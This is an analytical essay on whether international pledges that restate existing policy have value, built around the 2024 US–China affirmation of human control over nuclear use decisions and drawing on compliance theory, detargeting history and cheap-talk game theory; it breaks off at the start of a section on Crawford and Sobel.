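# Do international pledges that restate existing policy have real value?

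## The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons and what it restated

A restating pledge is a commitment from one state to another that requires only what the pledging state already does or has already announced. Governments make such pledges in summit communiqués, joint papers for treaty conferences and the summaries they release after meetings. Most are non-binding, meaning that they carry political weight but no legal force. No court can enforce them, and a later government can drop them without withdrawing from a treaty. Critics hold that a promise to carry on as before requires no sacrifice and changes nothing. Defenders reply that it can reveal a rival's intentions, settle what each side expects of the other, make it harder to change course, strengthen standards of conduct and lead to more demanding agreements.

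In November 2024 the United States and China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was already US policy. A few months earlier, in *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*, the State Department official Alexandra Bell (2024) had explained why her government wanted such statements on artificial intelligence (AI). She told a meeting held alongside the Non-Proliferation Treaty talks in Geneva that AI might give leaders better information in a crisis, but that new technologies could also affect the risks of miscalculation and escalation. She saw "significant value" in joint statements that assure other states about how a government will adopt the technology.

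### What the two presidents affirmed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. It was their third face-to-face meeting as presidents, and Biden had two months left in office. The public learned of the result from readouts, the summaries that each government published separately. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same wording in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), except with "stressed" in place of "affirmed".

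The two governments' accounts differed more in the sentences around the nuclear one. According to the White House, the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and they stressed a "prudent and responsible" approach to military AI. The first Chinese readout left out these points and kept only international cooperation and "AI for good for all". The spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a second text, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), about three and a half hours later, according to the ministry's time stamps. It restored the missing points, changed "stressed" to "affirmed" and listed the nuclear sentence among the meeting's "common understandings". Even the shorter first readout had kept the nuclear sentence almost word for word, so it looks as if the two sides had settled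 that wording in advance.

The nuclear sentence does not mention AI in any of the three texts. The link to AI comes from the surrounding paragraph and from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who told reporters in Lima that the statement concerned the intersection of AI and nuclear doctrine. Read literally, the sentence would also rule out an automatic launch device without AI.

Neither government's account mentions a signed document. The readouts don't define human control or specify who must decide, at what stage, or how much of the preparation a machine may do. They also provide for no inspections, data exchange or complaints procedure. According to the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked Sullivan to put "a little more meat on the bone". He replied that "you need to start somewhere", with basic principles, and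 referred the reporter to the readout. He called the result an agreement, and conceded that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He was concerned about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with strong AI industries might fail to reach a common view on anything in the field. He had no assurance that Donald Trump's incoming administration would carry the agreement forward, though Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

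### What each government had said before

Declaratory policy is what a government publicly says it will or will not do, as distinct from its plans and practice. The United States sets out much of its nuclear declaratory policy in the Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic Pentagon document. The Biden administration's version appeared on 27 October 2022 (Congressional Research Service, *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, 2022). In it, the US promised that in all cases it would keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons (US Department of Defense, *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, 2022). Keeping a human in the loop means that a process cannot be completed without a person's involvement.

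Washington had already made the promise internationally. In July 2022, three months before the review, France, the United Kingdom and the United States undertook to "maintain human control and involvement" over the same range of actions. They did so in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members. They called the undertaking "consistent with long-standing policy", so by its own wording it was a restatement, more than two years before Lima. In October 2024, a month before the two presidents met, the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum that barred the use of AI to get around existing launch protocols, according to *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024).

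The Lima sentence is also narrower than these American texts, so for the United States it repeated only part of a policy already in print. It covers "the decision to use nuclear weapons", while the 2022 texts also cover the steps that inform the decision and the steps that carry it out. A warning system that sifted radar data with no person checking the result might satisfy the Lima wording if a president still gave the order, but it would be hard to reconcile with what the United States promised in 2022.

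China's published position was more general. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) declared that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. It also called on major countries to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a phrase repeated almost unchanged in Lima. The Chinese government referred back to the paper in a later document on AI ethics, the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance*. The 2021 paper does not mention nuclear weapons, and China declined when other governments gave it chances to say that its commitment covered them. One could still argue that a nuclear missile is a "relevant weapon system" and that China had therefore committed itself in 2021.

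The clearest refusal was China's, at a September 2024 summit in Seoul on the military use of AI. About 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action" that repeated the language of the 2022 American, British and French paper on "human control and involvement". GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reports that China did not. Russia was not invited. The same report quotes Tarun Chhabra, the White House's director for technology and national security, calling human control "a long-stated U.S. policy". Experts quoted there said Beijing had told the United Nations that nuclear weapons should never be used and that powerful weapons should stay under human control, but had avoided an official statement directly connecting the two.

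Two months later, accounts of the Lima statement differed on what was new. The American public radio station NHPR, in *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), reported that China had made the statement for the first time, and the federally funded institute USIP (2024) agreed. Reuters, in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2024), and the German broadcaster DW, in *Biden, Xi Jinping meet for the last time at Peru summit* (2024), said only that the United States and China had never before made such a declaration. That could be true even if each government had said the same thing separately for years. The claim that the statement was new for China is stronger, and the record supports it. China stated a general principle in 2021 and refused in Seoul before it agreed to an explicit sentence naming nuclear weapons.

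China's reasons for accepting in November what it had turned down in September are less clear. When a reporter asked Sullivan about this in Lima, he said he could not speak to China's decision-making. The narrower wording may have helped, since China did not have to endorse "all actions". The setting may also have helped, because the two presidents agreed on the November sentence between themselves, whereas Washington and its partners had promoted the September document to a large audience. China had similarly stayed out of the US-authored Political Declaration on military AI, which more than 50 other governments had supported by mid-2024, according to *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024).

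### How the sentence came about

After leaving office, Sullivan gave his own account of the bargaining in a column that Mint, an Indian business newspaper, carried. He had an interest in the result, since he was national security adviser from 2021 to 2025 and, by Bell's account, laid out proposals in 2023 for the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain), including one to keep a human in the loop for nuclear command. He does not say that he negotiated the Lima sentence in person.

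Two claims in his column bear on how much the sentence was worth to Beijing. He writes that it took more than a year to negotiate, which would put the start no later than the autumn of 2023, around the time Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California. He also writes that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would open "daylight" between itself and Moscow by agreeing to it with Washington. The other evidence is consistent with both claims but proves neither. Bell reported in July 2024 that the five powers had reached no consensus on the American proposals, but she did not name the government responsible. Nover described months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks with Washington.

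On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, publicly asked China and Russia to commit to human control of nuclear weapons. He said that Washington, London and Paris had made that commitment and that "we would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", as Torode (2024) reported in *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*. He called this commitment "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior".

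Twelve days later the two governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva, following Biden and Xi's agreement at Woodside to bring their experts together. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and the Chinese one from the foreign ministry, four technology and planning agencies and a Communist Party foreign affairs office, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Neither list includes a defence ministry. In their summaries of the talks, the Americans raised China's "misuse" of AI and the Chinese objected to "restrictions and pressure", according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. The American statement does not mention nuclear weapons, and neither does the Chinese one as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's readout*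 (2024). Sullivan concedes in his column that the meeting "didn't produce any significant results", but says it helped both sides identify the areas of risk that needed more work.

In June 2024, China-US Focus reported that the Chinese delegates had used Geneva to press for looser American limits on technology exports and had proposed joint research. The delay may therefore have had little to do with nuclear weapons, and Beijing may have held back a sentence it could easily have agreed to in the hope of getting something in return. If so, there is no sign in the record that it succeeded. On the day of the Lima statement, Sullivan defended the export controls and said that his team would urge its successors to keep them. The same article predicted that unilateral statements, even if both governments made them in parallel, would run into "problems of verifying and enforcing compliance". The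 two governments made parallel statements in Lima five months later.

### Three ways to restate a policy

"It only restates existing policy" can mean three different things, and the objection has a different force in each case.

A pledge may match current practice, meaning the state already behaves as it promises to. It may match announced policy, meaning the state has already said publicly that it will behave this way, whether or not it does. Or it may match future conduct, meaning the state would have kept behaving this way without the pledge. A pledge that matches one of these often matches the others, but not always. Suppose a government has long declared that only people can launch its missiles while secretly maintaining a device that can launch them automatically. A pledge of human control would restate its announced policy, but keeping the pledge would require it to dismantle the device.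 Now suppose a government has no such device and no software good enough to trust with one. Its pledge matches current practice, but whether it also matches future conduct depends on what the government will want in fifteen years, when the software is better and a rival's missiles are faster.

The Lima sentence clearly repeated a published American position. There is also good evidence that the United States follows that position in practice, but it comes from the government itself, since outsiders cannot inspect American launch procedures. There is very little evidence about future conduct. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review was one administration's document, and Sullivan could offer no assurance about the next administration.

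China's case differs mainly in announced policy, where the sentence added something because Beijing had never applied its general principle to nuclear weapons so directly. The sentence probably matched Chinese practice, if Sullivan was right that no one was about to hand launch decisions to a machine, though nobody has verified this. Outsiders know even less about China's future conduct than about America's. The same words can therefore restate policy for one party and be new for the other. Washington made no commitment it had not already made in public, and it obtained a statement it had publicly requested since at least May.

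Critics who say that a pledge restating existing policy changes nothing are right only if the state would have behaved the same way without it. Political scientists measure this effect as the depth of cooperation, meaning how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. Critics can usually point to an earlier document containing the same sentence. That document shows that the state had already announced the policy, but not how the state would have behaved in a later crisis, or under a different president, if it had never repeated the policy to a rival.

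A pledge has value if later behaviour, beliefs or agreements differ from what they would have been without it. Behaviour would differ if, say, a defence ministry rejected a proposal to automate part of its launch system because the proposal conflicted with what its president had affirmed in Lima. Beliefs would differ if China's commitment led American planners to think a Chinese automatic launch less likely and to plan their own forces accordingly, though the difference would be harmful if they were wrong. Agreements would differ if a later text on warning systems or crisis hotlines started from the Lima sentence and could not have come about otherwise.

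Compliance alone settles very little on this test. If people are still making every nuclear decision in Washington and Beijing in 2044, that will be equally consistent with the critic's view that they would have done so anyway and the defender's view that the pledge was responsible. The useful evidence is what officials say to one another when they argue over a new system, how a rival revises its estimates, and what further agreements negotiators reach, because the two views predict different things there.

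## Why critics say such pledges change nothing

The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that nearly every nation keeps nearly all its obligations nearly all the time, and articles on international law have quoted him ever since. Meyer (2013), in *IL/IR Symposium*, points to a review of the research by Jana von Stein, who concluded that Henkin's claim isn't true. By the early 1990s, a group of lawyers and political scientists had taken the good record of compliance as grounds for optimism. They argued that if states comply when nobody punishes them, governments can write more ambitious agreements and expect the same compliance.

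Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accepted the evidence that governments comply with treaties but rejected the optimistic conclusions about cooperation drawn from it. Governments choose which agreements to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. High compliance may therefore show only that they promised what they already meant to do. The article is about treaties, but its argument applies most strongly to pledges that restate existing policy.

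### Easy music

Downs and colleagues use an invented story to explain the problem. A school board member has cut spending on music, and a music teacher writes that such cuts ruin school orchestras. To check, the board member goes to fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a rival district that has kept its music budget, and she counts the mistakes. The orchestras in both districts make about the same small number of mistakes, although hers now hold 75 per cent fewer rehearsals, so she decides that rehearsals make no difference.

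Judging orchestras by counting their mistakes may well mislead, because the count ignores how hard the pieces were. An orchestra that has had little time to rehearse can avoid embarrassment by playing Haydn instead of Mahler. Statisticians call this a selection problem, because the players chose the pieces with the likely number of mistakes in mind. States choose treaties in much the same way, considering how easily they can comply.

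The remedy is to measure difficulty as well as mistakes. For agreements, difficulty means the depth of cooperation, which Downs and colleagues define in principle as the share of the possible collective benefit in some field that an agreement captures. Nobody can observe that share, so in practice they use the departure from what states would otherwise have done. For tariffs or pollution, depth is the reduction written into the treaty, compared with an estimate of the level without one. The estimate can come from the level at signing or the trend in the years before it, though they admit that both methods are crude.

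By either method, the November 2024 pledge had zero depth for the United States, because the country already had the policy and showed no sign of abandoning it.

### The tariff model

Depth matters to the critics because it determines how much punishment an agreement needs. Downs and colleagues show this with two countries that tax each other's goods. They face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government does best in the short run by protecting its own industries, whatever the other does, yet both would gain if both cut their tariffs. Without a treaty, each charges a tariff of 100 per cent. A treaty commits both to the same cut. If either government cheats, it gets one period of protection while the other keeps its tariff low. Both tariffs then return to 100 per cent for some number of periods as punishment.

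The paper's appendix gives a formula for each government's welfare, with terms for its own tariff, its rival's tariff and the two combined. When both sides cut by *x* percentage points, the formula reduces to two short expressions:

- benefit of the treaty in each period = *Ax* − *Bx*²
- extra gain from cheating for one period = *Cx*²

Here *A*, *B* and *C* are positive constants. The gain from cheating depends on the square of the cut because a government that starts at its preferred tariff loses almost nothing from a small cut, and each further cut of the same size hurts it more. Cheating on a tiny cut therefore wins back almost nothing, while the rival's cut is valuable from the first percentage point. If the two governments double the cut, the benefit rises but less than doubles, while the gain from cheating quadruples.

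Whether the treaty holds depends on what a cheat would lose afterwards. Governments care less about the future than the present, so the model uses a discount factor of 0.95, which makes a benefit one period from now worth 95 per cent of the same benefit today. A cheat who loses the treaty for one period loses 0.95 of a period's benefit. Losing it for two periods raises the loss to about 1.85 periods' benefit (0.95 + 0.95²), and losing it permanently raises it to 19 (0.95 ÷ 0.05).

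Deterring cheating on a 5 per cent cut takes two periods of punishment, so the gain from cheating must be between 0.95 and 1.85 times the treaty's benefit per period. That ratio rises as the cut gets deeper, reaching 19 at a cut of 37.19 per cent. No deeper cut can last, because permanent punishment is the worst either side can threaten. Tariffs in this model therefore cannot fall below about 63 per cent, however much the two governments trust their negotiators.

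If two governments with 100 per cent tariffs promised to keep them there, both would comply perfectly without any punishment, and neither would gain anything. Critics see pledges that restate existing policy in the same way.

The exact figures depend on the constants and the discount factor, so 37.19 per cent has no meaning for real trade. The general result, that deeper agreements need heavier punishment, depends much less on those choices, but it does depend on the prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game, where nobody gains by departing from an arrangement that everyone else follows, an agreement needs no punishment and can still be useful. Downs and colleagues limited their claim to treaties that reduce some collectively harmful behaviour, and they accepted that an agreement such as the Moscow–Washington hot line might be valuable. They also wrote that there was nothing wrong with shallow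 agreements in themselves, but they objected to treating the success of shallow agreements as evidence that deep ones would succeed too.

### Arms control and the ozone layer

To test the argument, Downs and colleagues went through the arms-control agreements the United States had made since 1945. They reasoned that if enforcement didn't matter, many of these agreements would have sharply changed what states were doing without any penalties attached, but they found few that had.

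The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced an interim agreement in 1972 that froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles at the existing level. The United States was building none, and the Soviet Union was allowed to finish those it had under construction. Both could add submarine missiles and improve the missiles they had. SALT II, signed in 1979, required each side to reduce its launchers and bombers significantly, but the number of land-based missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads could grow by 40 per cent by 1985. With the cruise missiles permitted on bombers, the total number of nuclear weapons could rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues quote the arms-control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who saw "a remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and the weapons programmes that both sides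 had already planned.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of July 1991 cut the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 per cent and their warheads by 40 per cent, with no provision for enforcement. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of missiles. Downs and colleagues concede that these look like deep agreements that needed little enforcement, but doubt that they were as deep as they look. They say the comparison is with a political system that no longer exists, and that nobody would measure what NATO achieved by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards.

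The answer that states' interests had already changed is reasonable for START, since the Soviet Union dissolved five months after signing it. It is less convincing for the INF Treaty, signed four years before the dissolution. It also makes the critics' theory hard to refute, because they can give the same answer whenever states change course under an agreement. SALT is hard to judge too, because nobody knows how many missiles the two sides would have built if they had never talked. Downs and colleagues are probably right that SALT was shallow, but they judged it by the plans that existed at the time, and governments sometimes build more than they planned.

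Downs and colleagues read the Montreal Protocol in the same way. In the 1987 agreement, governments promised to cut chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it has a reputation as one of the great successes of environmental diplomacy. Downs and colleagues cite the economist Scott Barrett, who thought the protocol might have added little to what countries would have gained without cooperating. They also cite James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that governments had written down reductions that polluters "were voluntarily prepared to accomplish". They add that most of the cuts came before ratification. But governments signed the protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. A chemical company that expects a legal limit has a reason to cut early, so the cuts could have come early even if the treaty caused them.

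The evidence is better where agreements were more demanding. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and the signatories cheated on it heavily. Two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and the Japanese battleship *Yamato* weighed 95 per cent more than Japan had announced. The trade negotiators who lowered barriers further in the 1990s also strengthened the penalties. Under the old trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members had authorised retaliation only once. Under the World Trade Organization, retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects. Governments that expect a deep agreement to hold do seem to strengthen enforcement.

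### Missiles aimed at the ocean

None of those treaties restated existing policy. The 2024 statement is more like the detargeting pledges of the 1990s, in which countries promised not to aim nuclear missiles at one another.

Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin made the first of these in Moscow on 14 January 1994. The *Moscow Declaration* (1994), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, announced that by 30 May their strategic missiles "will not be targeted", and that the two countries would no longer run their nuclear forces from day to day on the presumption that they were enemies. A White House statement (1994) on the same day explained how this would work. A missile's computer stores several possible targets, and until then crews had kept American missiles set to a target from the war plans. Technicians would now leave the target setting empty on three of the four American missile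 types. The fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference point to keep its guidance aligned, so they would set it to a patch of open ocean. Russia told Washington that its own measures were comparable. The Pentagon reported on 31 May that it had finished, according to *Mutual Detargeting News*, a chronology kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

Both governments did promise a change, but it was very easy to undo. The American specialists Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, called the pledge a welcome gesture with "little military significance", because commanders could reload the targets within seconds. FAS gives a range of seconds to minutes. In January 1995 the head of Russia's missile forces, General Igor Sergeyev, told American television viewers that he could retarget and launch most of his missiles from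 his war room "in a matter of minutes", according to Waller's 1997 testimony to the US House of Representatives, *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative*. American Minuteman IIIs would take longer because each warhead had its own fixed target, according to a column from the time in The Moscow Times, *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort*.

Even the slower estimates, which are in minutes, are short for a force that is ready to fire. Blair and colleagues put the whole Russian sequence, from detecting an attack to sending out the launch order, at under 15 minutes. Three days after Sergeyev's interview aired, Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. Yeltsin opened the electronic case used to authorise a launch, the first time it had been used in an emergency, and consulted his advisers by telephone. After about eight minutes, officers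 worked out that the rocket was heading out to sea. It was an American scientific probe for studying the northern lights, and Norway had told Moscow about it weeks earlier. The detargeting pledge had been in effect for almost eight months, and the two presidents had declared that they would no longer presume enmity, but the warning system was still run on that presumption.

Defenders of detargeting relied mostly on the risk of accidents. They argued that if a missile were launched without authority, it would be better for it to land in the sea. The Moscow Times column made this case while admitting that outsiders could not check the new settings. Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, made the same case about China in June 1998, when he told reporters that such a promise would rule out a danger that was "not insubstantial" (White House transcript, 1998). Blair and colleagues rejected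 the argument, at least for Russian missiles, because a Russian missile launched with no target programmed would automatically return to its primary wartime target. The pledge would then give no protection in the case its supporters cared about most.

Later versions of the pledge came closer to only restating existing policy. In May 1997, just after signing an agreement with NATO in Paris, Yeltsin appeared to promise to remove the warheads from every missile aimed at a NATO country. Officials in Moscow corrected him, saying that crews would take the missiles off combat alert and erase their targets. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, pointed out that Russia had already done this with NATO's three nuclear-armed members, so the announcement was new only for the other members.

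The next year Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced in Beijing that neither country would aim its strategic nuclear weapons at the other, according to the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). The Chinese version in Beijing Review (2009) is almost the same. Berger listed the pledge among the summit's most important results in the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (1998). Ten days later a reporter asked Kenneth Bacon, the US Department of Defense (DoD) spokesman, whether American forces would have to do anything to honour it. Bacon replied, "Our forces have been detargeted since 1994" (DoD, 1998). The 1998 pledge therefore had no depth for Washington, because it required no change to American forces.

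China did give some ground. Diamond reports in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* that Beijing had earlier resisted the American proposal and insisted on linking it to a US promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Clinton got China's agreement without making that promise. As in Lima twenty-six years later, the United States restated its position and obtained a new statement from China. Diamond also reports critics' objections that nobody could verify the arrangement and that either side could retarget in minutes. Clinton said it would "completely eliminate" the chance of an accidental launch, but even on the most generous reading of the technology, the new settings could change only where a missile landed and could not prevent its launch.

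Blair and colleagues point to a more useful kind of step. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with 450 land-based missiles and the missiles on ten submarines. A week later Mikhail Gorbachev stood down more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines. Blair and colleagues wanted both countries to go further, for example by removing warheads, a step that would take weeks to reverse and that satellites could observe. The 1991 steps needed no treaty and no threat of punishment, which is evidence against the view that deep restraint always requires enforcement. But they don't support pledges that restate existing policy, because both presidents ordered changes to their forces.

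### Management instead of punishment

The scholars whom Downs and colleagues were criticising had their own account of why states comply. Its best-known statement is *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), by Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former senior US Air Force official. They argue that counting cannot settle whether states generally keep their agreements or break them whenever it suits them, because both are assumptions that researchers bring to the evidence. Chayes and Chayes find it more useful to assume that states tend to comply, and they think most violations have causes other than a calculated decision to cheat. The treaty may be ambiguous, the state may lack the means to carry it out, or circumstances may have changed. In their view, a treaty needs an acceptable level of compliance, which can be well short of perfect.

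Downs and colleagues use the term "managerial school" for those who would improve a weak agreement by managing it. If this school is right, governments should clarify the text, settle disputes by discussion, help those who can't afford to comply and make everyone's conduct visible.

Chayes and Chayes recognized that states can comply with a treaty without achieving its purpose. In a note, they describe how members of the whaling convention stayed within their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. They still thought compliance could serve as a first approximation of a treaty's effect. In another note, they report that the political scientist Robert Keohane found only forty theoretically interesting cases in two hundred years of American foreign relations in which an "inconvenient" commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. This could mean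 that the United States is unusually faithful to its commitments, or that American governments seldom promised anything inconvenient, as the critics would expect.

The two schools disagree most clearly about oil tankers. From 1954 governments limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. After 1978 they required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and almost every owner complied although the tanks were expensive. Managerial scholars credit the better design of the rule, since an inspector can see a tank more easily than a discharge. Downs and colleagues reply that port authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its owner about $20,000 a day. Both explanations are probably needed, because inspection made the penalty possible and owners would have had little to fear from inspection without the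 penalty.

The managerial view offers only limited support for pledges that restate existing policy. It relies on procedures for reporting, consultation and dispute settlement, and the Lima statement created none of these. Detargeting had no inspections either. One part of the view does apply. Chayes and Chayes quote Oran Young, another scholar of international agreements, who observed that routine compliance with rules is a deeply ingrained habit among bureaucrats. If officials turned a president's sentence into an internal regulation, later officials might follow it without asking whether it still suited them. A researcher who checked only for violations would miss this effect on behaviour.

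### Can compliance also understate effect?

The political scientist Lisa Martin later took the attack on compliance further, arguing that it is the wrong thing to study to find out what a treaty achieves, according to a post on the blog Duck of Minerva. In *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, Meyer (2014) accepts the distinction between compliance and effectiveness but uses it to argue against the pessimists. Meyer calls a rule effective if it changed a state's behaviour, whereas compliance means only that the behaviour meets the standard. States can therefore obey a rule that has no effect on them, or break one that has changed their behaviour a great deal.

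The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases shows how a country can comply with a treaty without the treaty having any effect. Governments measured their cuts from 1990. Russia's economy collapsed after that, so by the time it ratified the treaty, its emissions had already fallen enormously for unrelated reasons. Similarly, a government that pledges to do what its policy already requires is usually complying on the day it makes the pledge, for reasons unrelated to the pledge.

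Meyer is more interested in the opposite case, and concludes that low compliance doesn't prove a rule useless. A government may join a human rights treaty knowing that it will fall short, because the treaty gives domestic groups something to demand, and its record may improve even while it remains in violation. A government may also join to press its successors, who may not share its aims, to keep to a policy. And states often fight over what a rule means, so an apparent violation may be an attempt to renegotiate it.

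Meyer's argument is a good answer to people who dismiss international law whenever someone breaks it, but it only partly applies to pledges that restate policy. Nobody accuses Washington or Beijing of breaking the 2024 pledge, so low compliance isn't the problem. Whether a pledge can bind successors is more relevant, since Biden was about to leave office. But the governments in Meyer's examples joined institutions that could press their successors, or had independent courts and organised citizens at home, while the Lima sentence has no institution behind it. Meyer's point about contested meaning may matter more. "Human control" is vague enough for the two governments to argue over, and an argument about whether a particular warning system satisfies the pledge could settle questions that the presidents left open.

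### Temptation that comes later

The strongest objection to this critique is that its estimates can miss effects that appear later. Downs and colleagues define depth by comparing the agreement with what states would have done without it, for as long as it lasts. In practice, however, they estimate depth from the situation at signing or the trend before it. A pledge that restates existing policy therefore gets a depth of zero, even though it may restrain a government tempted to break it fifteen years later.

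Near the end of the paper, they grant that changes in technology, relative prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Such changes can also work against an agreement. They note that the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons was showing signs of strain because the weapons had become relatively cheaper. A country that cannot build a bomb gives up nothing by promising not to. If it later gains the means, the same promise becomes demanding.

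An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a government keeps a policy of human control over nuclear launch and has no wish to abandon it. For five years, the chance that it would abandon the policy is zero. Then automation improves, rivals' missiles get faster, and the yearly chance rises to 1 per cent, then 3 per cent and finally 6 per cent. Suppose also that a pledge to a rival reduces the chance in any year by one fifth.

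| Years | Yearly chance of abandoning the policy, no pledge | Yearly chance, with pledge | Policy still in place at end of period, no pledge | Policy still in place, with pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 6–10 | 1% | 0.8% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| 11–15 | 3% | 2.4% | 81.7% | 85.1% |
| 16–20 | 6% | 4.8% | 59.9% | 66.5% |

The pledge has no effect for the first five years, so a critic who measured its depth then would correctly report zero. After ten years it has raised the chance that the policy survives by one percentage point, after fifteen by about three and a half, and after twenty by more than six and a half. For a policy whose failure could contribute to a nuclear war, even a few points would justify adding a sentence to a summit text.

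All of this gain comes from the assumption that the pledge reduces the yearly chance by a fifth, which a critic has no reason to accept. In the tariff model, a bigger temptation requires a bigger punishment, and a pledge that restates existing policy carries none, so it might restrain a mildly tempted government but not a strongly tempted one. If the pledge instead reduces the chance by a fifth in years 6 to 10, by a tenth in years 11 to 15 and not at all after that, the gain is about two points after fifteen years and about one and a half by year 20.

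The disagreement is therefore about whether anything would make a government keep its pledge as its reasons to break it grow. Punishment by the rival probably would not, since neither side has threatened any, but political damage at home or abroad might. Even a pledge that restrained no one could be useful if the rival learned something from it.

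## What costless words can reveal

A rival can learn something from a pledge only if some potential signers would have refused to sign it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the rival can learn.

Suppose there are two kinds of state. Keepers will leave the decision to launch nuclear weapons with people, and automators will hand it to a machine once the technology is good enough. A rival starts out 90 per cent sure that it faces a keeper, and then the state signs a pledge of human control. The revised probability is the chance of meeting a keeper that signs, divided by the chance of meeting a state of either kind that signs:

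- if both kinds always sign: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9
- if automators sign only half the time: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95

In the first case the rival's belief doesn't change, as critics expect of a costless promise. In the second it rises by about five percentage points, which almost halves the rival's estimate of the danger, from 10 per cent to a little over 5.

The signing rates affect the answer only through their ratio. If keepers signed 80 per cent of the time and automators 40 per cent, the answer would again be about 0.95. A refusal would then be informative too. One keeper in five would refuse, against three automators in five, so a refusal would lower the rival's confidence from 0.9 to 0.75, a change about three times as large as the rise from a signature. A rival that saw one refusal and then one signature would end at about 0.86, still below the initial 0.9.

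The calculation does not apply directly to China's refusal in Seoul and its agreement in Lima, because the texts and settings differed. Still, anyone who thinks the Lima sentence was informative should explain why some automators would not have signed it, given that signing carried no penalty.

### Why an automator might refuse

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that cost nothing to send, bind no one and cannot be verified. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course, defined it as a game in which the message itself does not affect anyone's payoff, so only the listener's reaction matters to the speaker.

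If a listener ignores the speaker, the speaker has no reason to choose words according to the truth, and the listener is then right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and every cheap-talk game has one.

Whether the game also has an informative equilibrium depends on what the two sides want. If their interests are identical, the speaker can reveal everything and the listener can believe it. Words are useless if one side's gain is always the other's loss, or if the speaker wants the same reaction whatever the truth is. For example, if automators and keepers both only want their rivals to relax, both will sign, and the pledge won't show which type a signatory is.

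But some governments that automate a launch would want their rivals to know. One reason to automate is to make retaliation certain even if an attack kills the leadership, and that deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Such a government would probably refuse to pledge human control, because a rival that believed the pledge might think a strike on the capital could succeed. A government that automated to strike faster than its rival expected would want to hide the fact, so it would sign gladly. The Lima sentence is therefore better evidence against automation meant to guarantee retaliation than against automation meant to speed up a strike.

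### How much a biased speaker can say

In most real relationships, interests are partly shared and partly opposed. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what a better-informed speaker can convey in these cases. The simplest version of its model fits nuclear rivals reasonably well.

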